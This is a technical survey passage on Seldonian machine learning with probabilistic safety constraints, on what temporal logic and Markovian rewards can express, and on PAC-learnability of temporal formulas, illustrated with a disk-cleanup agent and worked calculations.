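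### The argument against demanding certainty

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), named their approach after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Asimov's First Law, as Stanford University (2019) quotes it, forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, to let a person come to harm. In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas explains that such laws require certainty, so robots that can't be certain are "paralyzed with indecision". Seldon addresses this problem by reasoning about safety in probabilities.

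The argument also applies to real problems such as insulin dosing. Too much insulin makes blood sugar dangerously low, too little leaves it too high, and no dosing rule is certain to prevent low blood sugar. A controller that had to be certain of causing no harm could therefore neither give a dose nor withhold one.

The strength of the argument depends on what the agent can check. In the disk example, the agent can look for a backup before each deletion, so it can follow the owner's rule every time and still free space. But nobody can check today whether the owner will want a file next year. An agent forbidden to delete anything the owner might ever want couldn't delete any files, so a rule about wanted files has to tolerate some mistakes.

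### Why a penalty is not enough

A designer could instead subtract a penalty for undesirable behaviour from the objective. Thomas and colleagues test this on invented data about job applicants. A program predicts each applicant's aptitude from a résumé score, which equals the applicant's aptitude plus random noise. The applicants form two groups of equal size, with average aptitudes of 1 and −1.

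The most accurate linear prediction is two-thirds of the résumé score. It averages 2/3 for the stronger group, which is 1/3 too low, and −2/3 for the weaker group, which is 1/3 too high. So the groups' average errors differ by 2/3. More data won't close this gap, because even the most accurate linear prediction has it.

Suppose the designer subtracts λ times the gap from the objective. λ must be about 4.9 to bring the gap down to 0.1 on average, and the researchers could find that value only by generating far more data than a user would normally have. The limit of 0.1 is much easier to choose because it is in the same units as the predictions. A penalty also doesn't account for the possibility that a line with a large gap may appear to have none in a small sample.

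### What the constraint guarantees

Thomas and colleagues therefore state the designer's problem as a search for a good algorithm:

$$\max_a f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $a$ is the learning algorithm, and $a(D)$ is the solution it returns, such as a policy. The function $f$ measures how useful the algorithm is. Each $g_i$ measures one kind of undesirable behaviour, and values above zero are unacceptable. Each $\delta_i$ is the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a solution with $g_i$ above zero. An algorithm is Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints, even if it doesn't achieve the highest possible $f$.

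In the disk example, suppose a program learns to recognise files that are safe to delete. The owner will accept mistakes on at most 2% of the files it examines, and sets $\delta = 0.05$. For a classifier θ,

$$g(\theta) = \Pr(\theta \text{ marks a file for deletion that the owner needs}) - 0.02$$

Thomas and colleagues warn that people often misunderstand what is random here. The probability in the constraint is over the training data. Any particular classifier either exceeds the 2% limit or doesn't. If the owner could collect 100 separate data sets and run the algorithm on each, about five at most would produce a classifier that exceeds it. (PAC guarantees, which come later, have a similar form.)

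An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), separates the chance that a solution causes harm from the chance that the algorithm returns a solution that is too harmful. The owner has limited the first to 2% and the second to 5%. If a classifier that exceeds the 2% limit could be wrong about every file, the chance of a mistake on the next file could be as high as $0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 7\%$.

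The 5% is the maximum share of data sets for which the algorithm returns a bad classifier, not the share of returned classifiers that are bad. If every classifier the algorithm could choose exceeds the limit, every one it returns will be bad, and the guarantee means only that it returns one for at most 5% of data sets.

### Choosing a candidate and testing it

A simple Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

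1. Split the data into candidate data $D_1$ and safety data $D_2$. The 2019 paper's regression algorithms put 20% in $D_1$ and 80% in $D_2$.
2. Using only $D_1$, choose one candidate: the solution that does best on the objective among those likely to pass the safety test.
3. Using only $D_2$, compute an upper bound on each $g_i$ for the candidate. The true value may exceed the bound with probability at most $\delta_i$.
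4. Return the candidate if every bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The split prevents the algorithm from choosing a candidate because it passed the test by chance, since only one candidate is tested on the safety data. If the algorithm instead tested 20 unacceptable classifiers, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. A learning algorithm may consider millions of classifiers.

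The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the algorithm chooses its candidate, but a poor choice leads to more refusals. Candidates often look safer on $D_1$ than they are, so UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* doubles the margin of error when predicting whether a candidate will pass, a fix it calls a hack.

### One test, two bounds

Suppose the owner has labelled 2,500 files as needed or not needed, and the algorithm sets aside 2,000 of them for the safety test. The candidate wrongly marks 20 of the 2,000 for deletion, an observed error rate of 1%, so the estimate of $g$ is $0.01 - 0.02 = -0.01$. The algorithm must add a margin to this estimate to account for chance.

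Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that is valid for any distribution of independent values within a known range $b$. With $m$ files, the bound is

$$-0.01 + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} = -0.01 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{4000}} \approx 0.017$$

The range is 1 here because each file is either a mistake or not. The bound is above zero, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

The alternative is Student's *t*, which uses the spread σ observed in the sample (about 0.0995):

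$$-0.01 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1} \approx -0.01 + \frac{0.0995}{\sqrt{2000}} \times 1.65 \approx -0.006$$

This bound is below zero, so the algorithm returns the classifier. With Hoeffding's inequality, the algorithm would need about 15,000 held-out files to reach the same decision at the same observed error rate.

Student's *t* assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is usually only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions quasi-Seldonian. On the job-applicant data, with a limit of 0.1 on the gap, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time. The *t* version needed about 10,000 and still broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials.

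The approximation is least reliable for rare harms. Suppose a classifier's true error rate is 4%, twice the 2% limit, and the safety data contain only 50 files. There is a 13% chance that the classifier makes no mistakes on them ($0.96^{50} \approx 0.13$). The observed spread is then zero, so the *t* margin is also zero and the classifier passes, even though the owner asked for at most a 5% chance of passing a classifier that exceeds the limit. For simple yes-or-no outcomes, an exact binomial test avoids this problem and needs less data than Hoeffding's inequality. With this test, 149 files without a mistake are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 2%.

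### Typing a constraint as an equation

The user has to specify $g$ somehow, and many users are not statisticians. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* describes an interface that Stephen Giguere proposed, in which the user types an equation over named quantities such as error rates for men and women. The program already knows how to estimate each quantity. For example, a user who wants a program's mean squared errors (MSE) for men and women to differ by at most 1 can type

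`|MSE_Male − MSE_Female| − 1`

The program turns the equation into a parse tree, with the named quantities and the constant at the bottom and the operations above them. It computes a confidence interval for each named quantity and combines the intervals on the way up. With invented intervals, the calculation goes as follows:

| Part of the equation | Interval |
|---|---|
| `MSE_Male` | 1.2 to 1.8 |
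| `MSE_Female` | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| `MSE_Male − MSE_Female` | 1.2 − 2.1 = −0.9 to 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3 |
| absolute value | 0 to 0.9 |
| absolute value − 1 | −1 to −0.1 |

The upper end of the last interval is below zero, so the candidate passes. The intervals at the bottom must all hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, so an equation with more quantities needs wider intervals or more data. The method is cautious because it combines the worst ends of the intervals, which are unlikely to occur together.

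Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit* (2023), built this interface into free software. Users can assemble an equation from blocks on a screen and choose δ, then train an ordinary model such as a neural network under the constraint. The equations resemble logical formulas in that people can read them and programs can parse them. But they relate averages and rates, and have no way to say "for every file". (A later section considers how to add quantifiers.)

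A user who can't write an equation can label past outcomes instead. The disk owner would mark the runs in which the agent lost something important. If $U$ is such a loss and $\theta_{\text{cur}}$ is the current policy, the constraint becomes

$$\Pr\big(\Pr(U \mid a(D)) \le \Pr(U \mid \theta_{\text{cur}})\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The algorithm may then change the policy only if it can establish, with the stated confidence, that losses won't become more frequent. The owner has to recognise a loss but doesn't need to know its cause.

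### The 2019 experiments

Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict their average university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. According to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the difference between the errors for men and women was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Two quasi-Seldonian algorithms had to keep this difference within 0.05 points with 95% confidence. Both succeeded and never returned "No Solution Found".

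The researchers then had programs predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Their algorithms enforced all five, while each of two existing methods for fair classification violated at least one, partly because the existing methods didn't let users specify whichever definition they wanted.

The other experiment used a detailed patient simulator to study the rule that an insulin pump uses to calculate a dose before a meal. The constraint was that a new rule must not make low blood sugar more prevalent than under the current rule. A standard learning algorithm often broke this constraint even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

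However, the standard algorithm always had to propose a new rule, while the Seldonian one could keep the existing rule. The comparison is therefore better evidence for testing before making a change than for this particular test. Stanford University reported that the group was not ready to try the algorithm on real people.

### Estimating the effects of a new model from old records

The insulin records came from the old dosing rule, so the algorithm had to estimate what would have happened under a new one. Models that inform decisions about people raise the same problem. A bank knows how its past loan decisions affected its customers, but not how a new model's decisions would have affected them.

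*Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents THEIA, an algorithm that builds an accurate classifier while limiting its "repercussions", meaning measurable effects on people after a decision. Earlier methods needed a model of how predictions lead to these effects, but THEIA needs only records from a previous classifier, including the probability with which that classifier made each prediction.

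It relies on importance sampling, which gives more weight to outcomes that the new model would make more likely:

$$\hat R = \frac{\pi(X, \hat Y)}{\beta(X, \hat Y)}\,R$$

Here $X$ describes a person, $\hat Y$ is the old classifier's prediction, $R$ is the observed effect, and β and π are the probabilities that the old and new classifiers give to that prediction. Suppose the old classifier approved a certain kind of applicant 50% of the time, and the new one would approve them 80% of the time. Effects after approvals get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and effects after refusals get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average then matches the new classifier's expected effect. This fails if the old classifier never approved such applicants, because the records then contain no effects of approvals to reweight.

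THEIA uses these estimates in the same candidate-and-test design. Weber and colleagues prove that THEIA satisfies the constraints with the stated confidence. They also prove that, if an acceptable classifier exists and some technical conditions hold, the probability that THEIA finds one approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

The researchers tested THEIA on data about young people leaving foster care and about 250,000 people who had asked for loans. Each constraint required a group's average repercussions to be no worse than under the old classifier, with 90% confidence. Every classifier that THEIA returned satisfied the constraints. In the foster-care experiment, it returned a classifier 90% of the time once it had 12.5% of the available data. The other methods kept violating at least one constraint, which isn't surprising because they were enforcing other definitions of fairness. The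 researchers generated the foster-care repercussions with a formula, so that experiment is a better test of the statistics than of real effects on people.

Importance sampling is harder to use for an agent that makes many decisions in a row, because the weights multiply. After twenty decisions with a weight of 1.6 each, one run counts about 12,000 times, so a few unusual runs can dominate the estimate. UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists a method that uses a model of the environment instead, but relying on a model gives up some of the advantage over shields.

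### Three objections

The guarantee assumes the future resembles the data. If the disk owner changes jobs, last year's labels may not show which files matter now, and the 95% confidence no longer applies. Researchers have relaxed this assumption in several ways. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research* lists a 2022 method for models whose users differ demographically from the people in the training data, and the toolkit's site lists others for changing environments and corrupted data. In Weber and colleagues' loan experiment, THEIA satisfied its constraints even when the effect of decisions on clients changed, but their proof doesn't cover such changes, which they leave to future work. Any such guarantee, like a shield's model, has to assume something about how the world may change.

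Another drawback is that the software often refuses to return a model. In an example with simulated house prices, Hoag and colleagues' software returned none until it had about 1,000 data points. Refusing is harmless if the existing policy is acceptable, since the user can keep it. Thomas and colleagues concede that their approach may not work where a decision is unavoidable and "No Solution Found" is not an option. The user also can't tell from a refusal whether there was too little data or the constraints contradict each other. Several common definitions of fairness, for example, can't all hold at once. With logical formulas, a program can sometimes find a contradiction before anyone collects data. After a refusal, the user needs entirely new safety data for the next test, because a bad candidate would eventually pass if the tests were repeated on the same data.

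The third difficulty is that the algorithm can constrain only what it can estimate. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess robot that broke a child's finger, and note that an ordinary user would struggle to write an equation forbidding this. Labelling outcomes helps if the data contain such accidents, but serious ones may be too rare to appear. To show with 95% confidence that an accident happens in fewer than one game in a million, the designer would need about three million games without one. A rule that stops the arm whenever a hand is over the board would not require those games, although someone would still have to measure how reliably the robot detects hands.

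## What formulas and rewards can each express

A common argument for formulas is that they can express tasks that rewards cannot. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of going to a place and then returning to the start. The formula `F(there ∧ X F start)` expresses this task, but a Markovian reward cannot depend on whether the agent is on its way out or back. Whether the argument holds depends on what counts as expressing a task.

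Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider two standards for whether a reward expresses a task. The weaker standard requires the reward to make the desired policy optimal. Some reward meets this standard for every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, since the designer can give a reward of 1 when the agent follows that policy and 0 otherwise. But the designer must then already know the right policy, so the agent has nothing left to discover.

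Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger standard, which requires the reward to rank all policies as the designer would. They argue that agents seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training may produce.

### Two backups a day

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and colleagues study three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward captures.

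Two states are enough to show this. Suppose an agent copies the thesis every morning and every evening, each time to tape 1 or tape 2, and the owner wants the two latest copies to be on different tapes. The states are "morning" and "evening", and each leads to the other. The policy (1,2) uses tape 1 in the morning and tape 2 in the evening. The acceptable policies are (1,2) and (2,1), and the unacceptable ones are (1,1) and (2,2).

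Let $m_i$ be the reward for using tape $i$ in the morning and $e_j$ the reward for using tape $j$ in the evening. Starting in the morning, policy $(i,j)$ has the value

$$V(i,j) = m_i + \gamma e_j + \gamma^2 m_i + \dots = \frac{m_i + \gamma e_j}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The morning and evening choices contribute separately, so

$$V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2)$$

If both acceptable policies are optimal, the left side of the equation is twice the maximum value. Neither term on the right can exceed the maximum, so both must equal it, and the two unacceptable policies are optimal too. The equation also rules out any reward that gives both acceptable policies higher values than both unacceptable ones, even if the acceptable policies differ in value.

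The owner could settle for one acceptable policy and give a reward of 1 for using tape 1 in the morning and 1 for using tape 2 in the evening. This makes (1,2) optimal, but (2,1), which is just as good for the owner, gets no reward and ranks below the two policies that use a single tape.

Abel and colleagues give another example, in which an agent on a grid may walk in any direction but must never change it. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures are therefore not confined to contrived examples, but since real tasks are not random sets of policies, these tests don't show how often designers will run into the problem.

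The paper gives an algorithm that, for a known environment, either constructs a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The algorithm is less useful when the environment is uncertain, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

As Bowling and colleagues point out, these limits depend on the designer's choice of states. If the state also records which tape the agent used last, a reward of 1 for switching tapes solves the problem. The formula

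$$\mathsf{G}(\textit{tape1} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\textit{tape2}) \wedge \mathsf{G}(\textit{tape2} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\textit{tape1})$$

needs no such change by the designer, but a program that translates it into a reward makes the same change automatically when it adds the automaton's state. So the example shows that formulas can express more than memoryless rewards, and leaves open whether they can express more than rewards with memory.

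Several rewards, each with a minimum, would also work. The owner could count the uses of each tape separately and require both counts to be above zero. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of Markovian rewards can pick out that set.

### Reaching a goal, sooner or later

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that the formula `F goal` has no general translation into a discounted reward, even if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

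Suppose a robot can choose between a shortcut and a detour. The shortcut reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck forever. The detour always reaches the goal, in 20 steps. Under the formula, the detour scores 1 and the shortcut 0.9. A designer who wants a discounted reward could pay 1, once, in the step after the robot arrives:

| Discount γ | Shortcut, $0.9\gamma$ | Detour, $\gamma^{20}$ | Better route under the reward |
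|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.818 | shortcut |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.980 | detour |

The ranking changes at a discount of about 0.9945. A discount of 0.999 works for this detour, but if the detour took 200 steps, its value would be $0.999^{200} \approx 0.819$, and the robot would take the shortcut again. For any discount below 1, a long enough detour reverses the ranking. The designer could calculate a safe discount from the length of the detour and the odds of the shortcut, but the robot is supposed to learn both.

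In the theorem, a translation takes the states, actions, labels and formula, but not the transition probabilities, and produces a reward and a discount. It preserves optimality if, for any transition probabilities, every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the formula.

Alur and colleagues prove that no such translation exists by giving the agent a choice between a shortcut to the goal and a waiting room. Suppose at first that the shortcut always works and that the agent can never leave the waiting room. Under any correct reward, the shortcut must then have a higher return than the waiting room by some margin ε. Because of discounting, the rewards after some step $t$ add up to at most ε/2.

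Now suppose the probabilities change very slightly, so that the shortcut occasionally fails and an agent in the waiting room has a tiny chance of moving to the goal at each step. Almost nothing changes in the first $t$ steps, and later steps matter too little to make up the margin, so the shortcut still ranks higher under the reward. But an agent in the waiting room will now reach the goal eventually with probability 1, while an agent that takes the shortcut may not, so the waiting room ranks higher under the formula. The argument also works, with small changes, for formulas that forbid something forever.

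The proof needs runs of unlimited length. With a fixed horizon, paying at the last step still works, as an earlier section explained. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe two other ways around the theorem. One is to choose the discount to suit the MDP, which works for any LTL formula but requires knowledge of the transition probabilities. The other is to use a discounted version of LTL, in which events count for less the later they happen. This version translates directly into a discounted reward, but only because it gives up the original meaning of "eventually". (Averaging the reward over the whole run is another option, which the next section considers.)

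The formula `F goal` says only that the robot eventually reaches the goal, so it gives the same score to a robot that arrives after 20 steps and one that arrives after 20 million. A designer may well want to give up that meaning and favor earlier arrival. A formula can include a deadline, but it then treats arriving one step late as no better than never arriving. A discounted reward is a more natural way to express a gradual preference for arriving sooner.

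### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues compared the expressiveness of 17 ways of specifying objectives. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, considering only policies that depend on the current state alone.

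LTL, discounted reward machines and average rewards turn out to be incomparable: each can express a ranking that neither of the other two can. Three small cases account for most of this:

| Desired ranking | LTL | Discounted reward machine | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaving a state is best, and any chance of leaving at each step, however small, is as bad as leaving at once | yes | no | yes |
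| Three runs with certain outcomes, ranked best, middle and worst | no | yes | yes |
| Of two runs that differ only in their first few steps, one is better | yes | yes | no |

The disk agent can illustrate the top row. Suppose it deletes the unsaved thesis with probability α each day. The formula `G ¬deleting(thesis)` scores 1 if α is 0. For any larger α it scores 0, because over an infinite run the agent will eventually delete the thesis. Now suppose a reward pays 1 at the start of each day on which the thesis still exists, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The expected return is

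$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.9(1-\alpha)}$$

which is 10 for α = 0, about 9.91 for α = 0.001, and 1 for α = 1. To match the formula, a discounted reward would have to score every α above zero equally and α = 0 higher. It can't, because its score changes smoothly with α and has no room for a jump.

Logic can express this ranking and discounted rewards cannot, but few owners would want it. An agent with α = 0.001 keeps the thesis for nearly three years on average, which is much better than deleting it today, yet the ranking treats the two as equally bad.

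The middle row shows a case where a reward can express something a formula cannot. If the agent's surroundings are fully predictable, each deterministic policy produces a single run, and a formula is either true or false of that run. The formula can therefore only sort policies into two groups, while a reward can rank three policies by assigning them 1, 0 and −1. This is why the disk formula could not distinguish between losing the thesis, losing less important files and waiting forever.

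Average rewards fail in the bottom row because the rewards from a finite number of steps do not change an average over infinitely many. If the agent receives a single penalty on its first day and then behaves perfectly forever, its average is the same as if it had never received the penalty.

Some formalisms in the comparison can express all three rankings. One lets the designer assign any number to any run. Another lets the designer rank policies in any order, so by definition it can express everything. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is practical to optimise in general. Expressive power is therefore a weak reason to prefer a formalism unless the designer needs one of the rankings it adds.

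### Degrees of success

Formulas with degrees of truth can sort behaviors into more than two groups. Nottingham and colleagues trained one agent on 50,000 random formulas of this kind about three objectives on a grid: staying on the road, avoiding hazards and moving right. On 100 formulas it had not seen, the agent did almost as well as agents each trained on one of them.

They write that formal languages can express everything that weights can, and more. This isn't true of their own language, which has no addition. Its "and" takes the smaller of two scores and its "or" takes the larger, so a gain on one objective can never make up for a loss on the other at a fixed rate. The language therefore has no formula for "dusting matters twice as much as sweeping". A weighted sum can express that, but not "dust at least half the house". A designer could express both by adding weights to the logic,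 but would then have to choose the weights.

### Several objectives and attitudes to risk

An earlier section used the smaller of two scores as a single reward, which could select a balanced plan that no weighted sum would. The agent receives this reward at the end of a run. Because the reward depends on both totals, it is Markovian only if the state includes them.

Skalse and Abate prove a general limit of this kind. Suppose a designer has several rewards and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on each. A single Markovian reward over the same states can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the rewards does. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes each of the following rules:

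- Maximise the worst of the expected returns.
- Put the objectives in strict order of priority.
- Count how many objectives reach a threshold.
- Maximise one return while keeping another above a minimum.

The last rule combines an objective with a constraint. No fixed penalty $w$ reproduces its full ranking of policies, though a well-chosen one may still lead to the same best policy.

Risk causes a similar problem. Skalse and Abate compare a certain reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5, but a cautious designer might prefer the certain 5. Economists model this caution with a utility that grows more slowly as the total rises. With a square-root utility, for example, the certain reward has a utility of $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ and the gamble has an expected utility of $\sqrt{11}/2 \approx 1.66$.

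If an agent's utility is the square root of its total reward, the first 5 units add 2.24 to its utility and the next 5 add only 0.93. A Markovian reward can't express this step by step unless the state includes the running total, which makes the state space much larger. A formula such as "eventually the total reaches 5" also ranks a certain 5 units above a gamble that might yield less, but it treats a total of 50 as no better than a total of 5.

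Neither formulas nor rewards can express a simple limit on risk. Suppose an owner wants the agent to free the disk with probability at least one half, and has no preference among policies that meet this requirement. Subramani and colleagues show that no assignment of numbers to runs gives this ranking. Let a successful run be worth $x$ and a failed one $y$. The owner prefers certain success to certain failure, so $x > y$. But the owner is indifferent between certain success and an even chance of success, so $x = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 y$, which gives $x = y$ and contradicts $x > y$.

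The argument also applies to temporal formulas, because they assign 1 or 0 to each run. The designer has to put the probability into the specification itself, as in probabilistic temporal logics and Seldonian constraints. This preference violates the independence axiom, as does the owner's limit on the risk to the thesis.

### What quantifiers add

These comparisons all use propositional formulas. The limits above also apply to quantified formulas over a fixed, finite set of objects, because quantifiers there are shorthand for lists of ground instances and add nothing to what a formula can express.

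But the expansion can be long. With 1,000 files, the owner's rule about deletions has 1,000 instances. The rule that every file has a copy, $\forall f\,\exists g\;\textit{copy\_of}(g,f)$, expands into a million statements about pairs of files. In general, $k$ nested quantifiers over $n$ objects produce $n^k$ instances.

If the number of files has no limit, no propositional formula over facts about individual files is equivalent to the quantified rule. A propositional formula has finite length, so it can mention only finitely many files. Two traces can therefore differ only in whether the agent backed up a deleted file that the formula doesn't mention. The formula has the same truth value on both traces, but the rule is true of the trace with the backup and false of the other.

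A designer can keep a quantifier out of the formula by using a proposition such as `unsafe` and evaluating the quantifier in the labelling code, but only when the rule concerns one moment at a time. The formula `∀f F backed_up(f)` requires every file to be backed up eventually, so an automaton has to remember which files have been backed up. If the number of files has no limit, no finite automaton has enough states, and the designer needs memory that can grow, like the buffer of a First-Order Reward Machine.

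Rewards can also quantify over objects, because a reward is usually a program and a program can loop over the files. The penalty $w$ for deleting an unsaved file already applied to every file, including ones that the owner had not yet created. Rewards can count too, for example by subtracting 1 for each lost file. A first-order formula can state that at least three files have backups by using three variables for three different files. But when the number of files is unknown, it can't state that more than half of them have backups unless the language also includes some arithmetic for counting. For rules about many objects, the main advantage of a formula is that another program can analyse it, for example to look for contradictions.

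### Comparing runs

Some requirements concern several runs together. Suppose a program decides one loan application per run, and the designer wants men and women with otherwise identical applications to get the same decision. A program that approves everyone or refuses everyone meets this requirement, but one that approves men and refuses women does not.

But every run of the unfair program is also a run of one of the fair ones, since a man's approval could come from the first and a woman's refusal from the second. So any temporal formula that is true of every run of both fair programs is also true of every run of the unfair one.

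Rewards can't express this fairness requirement for the same reason as in the two-tape example, with "man" and "woman" in place of "morning" and "evening", and the two decisions in place of the tapes. The expected values of the two fair programs add up to the same total as those of the two unfair ones, so no reward for individual runs can rank both fair programs above both unfair ones.

HyperLTL, which Michael Clarkson and colleagues introduced in 2014, extends LTL with quantifiers over traces. A designer can use it to require that, for all traces π and π′, if the two applications differ only in the applicant's sex, the decisions are the same. If a single trace covers all the applicants, ordinary quantifiers over people are enough. Definitions of fairness that compare average errors between groups need probabilities or rates, which the equations in a Seldonian algorithm provide.

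A trace also doesn't show what the agent could have done. Skalse and Abate call instructions such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state" modal tasks. A robot that chooses to stay in an unlocked room may produce the same trace as one that has locked itself in, but only the first has followed the instruction. Skalse and Abate prove that Markovian rewards typically can't express such tasks, and LTL has the same difficulty because it describes one trace at a time.

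Computation tree logic (CTL), which describes the branching possibilities at each moment, expresses the instruction as `AG EF start`, which means that whatever happens, some continuation leads back to the start. A designer who knew the MDP could instead label the states from which the robot can return and use that label in an ordinary formula or reward. In an unknown MDP, the robot has to find out which states those are, and it may have to go through a door to learn that the door locks behind it.

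## Whether a learner can guarantee that it satisfies a formula

A robot that must learn which doors lock behind it can try each door only a limited number of times, so its model of its surroundings is always an estimate. For discounted rewards, some algorithms can still guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of trials that the designer can calculate beforehand, but for most temporal formulas, no algorithm can give such a guarantee.

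The guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct." The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose score is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Alur and colleagues use a variant for algorithms that keep revising their policy. It limits how many of the policies the algorithm ever produces may fall more than ε short of the best score, but not when those policies occur.

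As with a Seldonian algorithm, the probability is over the data that the learner collects. But a Seldonian algorithm may return "No Solution Found", while a PAC algorithm has to succeed in every environment of the given size. The guarantee covers only the final policy. During learning the agent may do anything, and Yang and colleagues allow it to return to the starting state at any time. A disk agent could delete the thesis a few hundred times while learning not to delete it, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

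### Why discounting makes a guarantee possible

With discounting, the distant future hardly counts. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, everything from step $H$ onwards adds at most

$$\gamma^H + \gamma^{H+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

to the return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this drops below 0.01 at $H = 917$. Two runs that agree on their first 917 steps therefore have returns within 0.01 of each other, whatever happens later. The same tolerance needs 66 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 11,500 for $\gamma = 0.999$.

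A limited horizon also limits the effect of a wrong estimate. Suppose the agent estimates that its tape drive never ruins a tape, when it actually does so once in 10,000 steps on average. The drive has about a 9% chance of ruining a tape within 917 steps, but over an endless run it is certain to ruin one. More trials can make the estimates accurate enough for any fixed horizon. On an endless run, though, mistaking a small probability for zero can invalidate the guarantee, however small the error is.

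*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) turns this intuition into a general condition. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance, there is a horizon $H$ such that the scores of any two runs with the same first $H$ steps differ by at most that tolerance. The paper proves that every such objective is PAC-learnable, at least when counting only samples and not computing time. If a program can also approximate the score of a run to any accuracy, the learning is computable.

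Their proof treats every possible history of $H$ steps as a separate state. With three states, two actions and a 66-step horizon, that makes more than $10^{51}$ histories, so the proof establishes that a guarantee exists but doesn't provide a practical way to get one. (For ordinary discounted rewards, researchers have far more efficient algorithms.)

### The theorem about temporal formulas

A formula gives each run a score of 1 or 0, so two scores are within 0.5 of each other only if they are equal. A formula can therefore be continuous only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Disk use is below 90% now and at the next step" meets this condition. `F disk_low` does not, because a run that has freed no space after a million steps may still do so later. The ban on deleting unsaved files does not meet it either, because a run with no violation so far may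 still contain one later.

Yang and colleagues proved in their earlier paper that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a horizon $H$ such that runs with the same first $H$ steps either all satisfy it or all violate it. Alur and colleagues independently proved that formulas about reaching something eventually or avoiding something forever are not PAC-learnable.

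The positive half of the theorem is easier to prove, because a finitary formula translates into a reward given at the end of a fixed horizon, and PAC algorithms for such rewards already existed. The proof of the negative half relies on a pair of environments that a learner can't tell apart in time.

A robot is in a room with a red button and a blue button, and its formula is `F h`, "eventually reach h". In environment R, each press of the red button takes the robot to h with probability $p$, and each press of the blue button takes it to a dead end, q, with probability $p$. Otherwise the robot stays in the room. Environment B is the same with the colours swapped. The best policy is to keep pressing the button that can lead to h, which reaches h with probability 1 for any $p > 0$. Pressing only the other button never reaches h.

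Suppose $p = 0.0001$ and the robot gets 1,000 presses to learn from. The chance that it leaves the room even once is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

Otherwise, all 1,000 presses have had no effect, just as they would have in the other environment. Choosing buttons at random doesn't help, because under any policy the robot eventually leaves the room, and the press that gets it out leads to h in one environment and to q in the other. Its probabilities of reaching h in the two environments therefore sum to 1, so no policy can have a probability above 0.5 in both. In at least one of them, the learner's chance of finding a nearly optimal policy is at most $0.095 + 0.905 \times 0.5 \approx 55\%$.

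For a failure probability of δ in both environments, the number of samples $N$ must satisfy $\tfrac12(1-p)^N \le \delta$, or

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

| Probability $p$ that a press has an effect | Samples needed for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least 22 |
| 0.01 | at least 230 |
| 0.0001 | at least 23,025 |
| 0.000001 | about 2.3 million |

The designer knows that there are three states and two buttons, but not the value of $p$. Any fixed limit on the number of samples the algorithm uses will be too low for some sufficiently small $p$. Better exploration would not help, because the proof already allows the learner to try any action in any state on demand.

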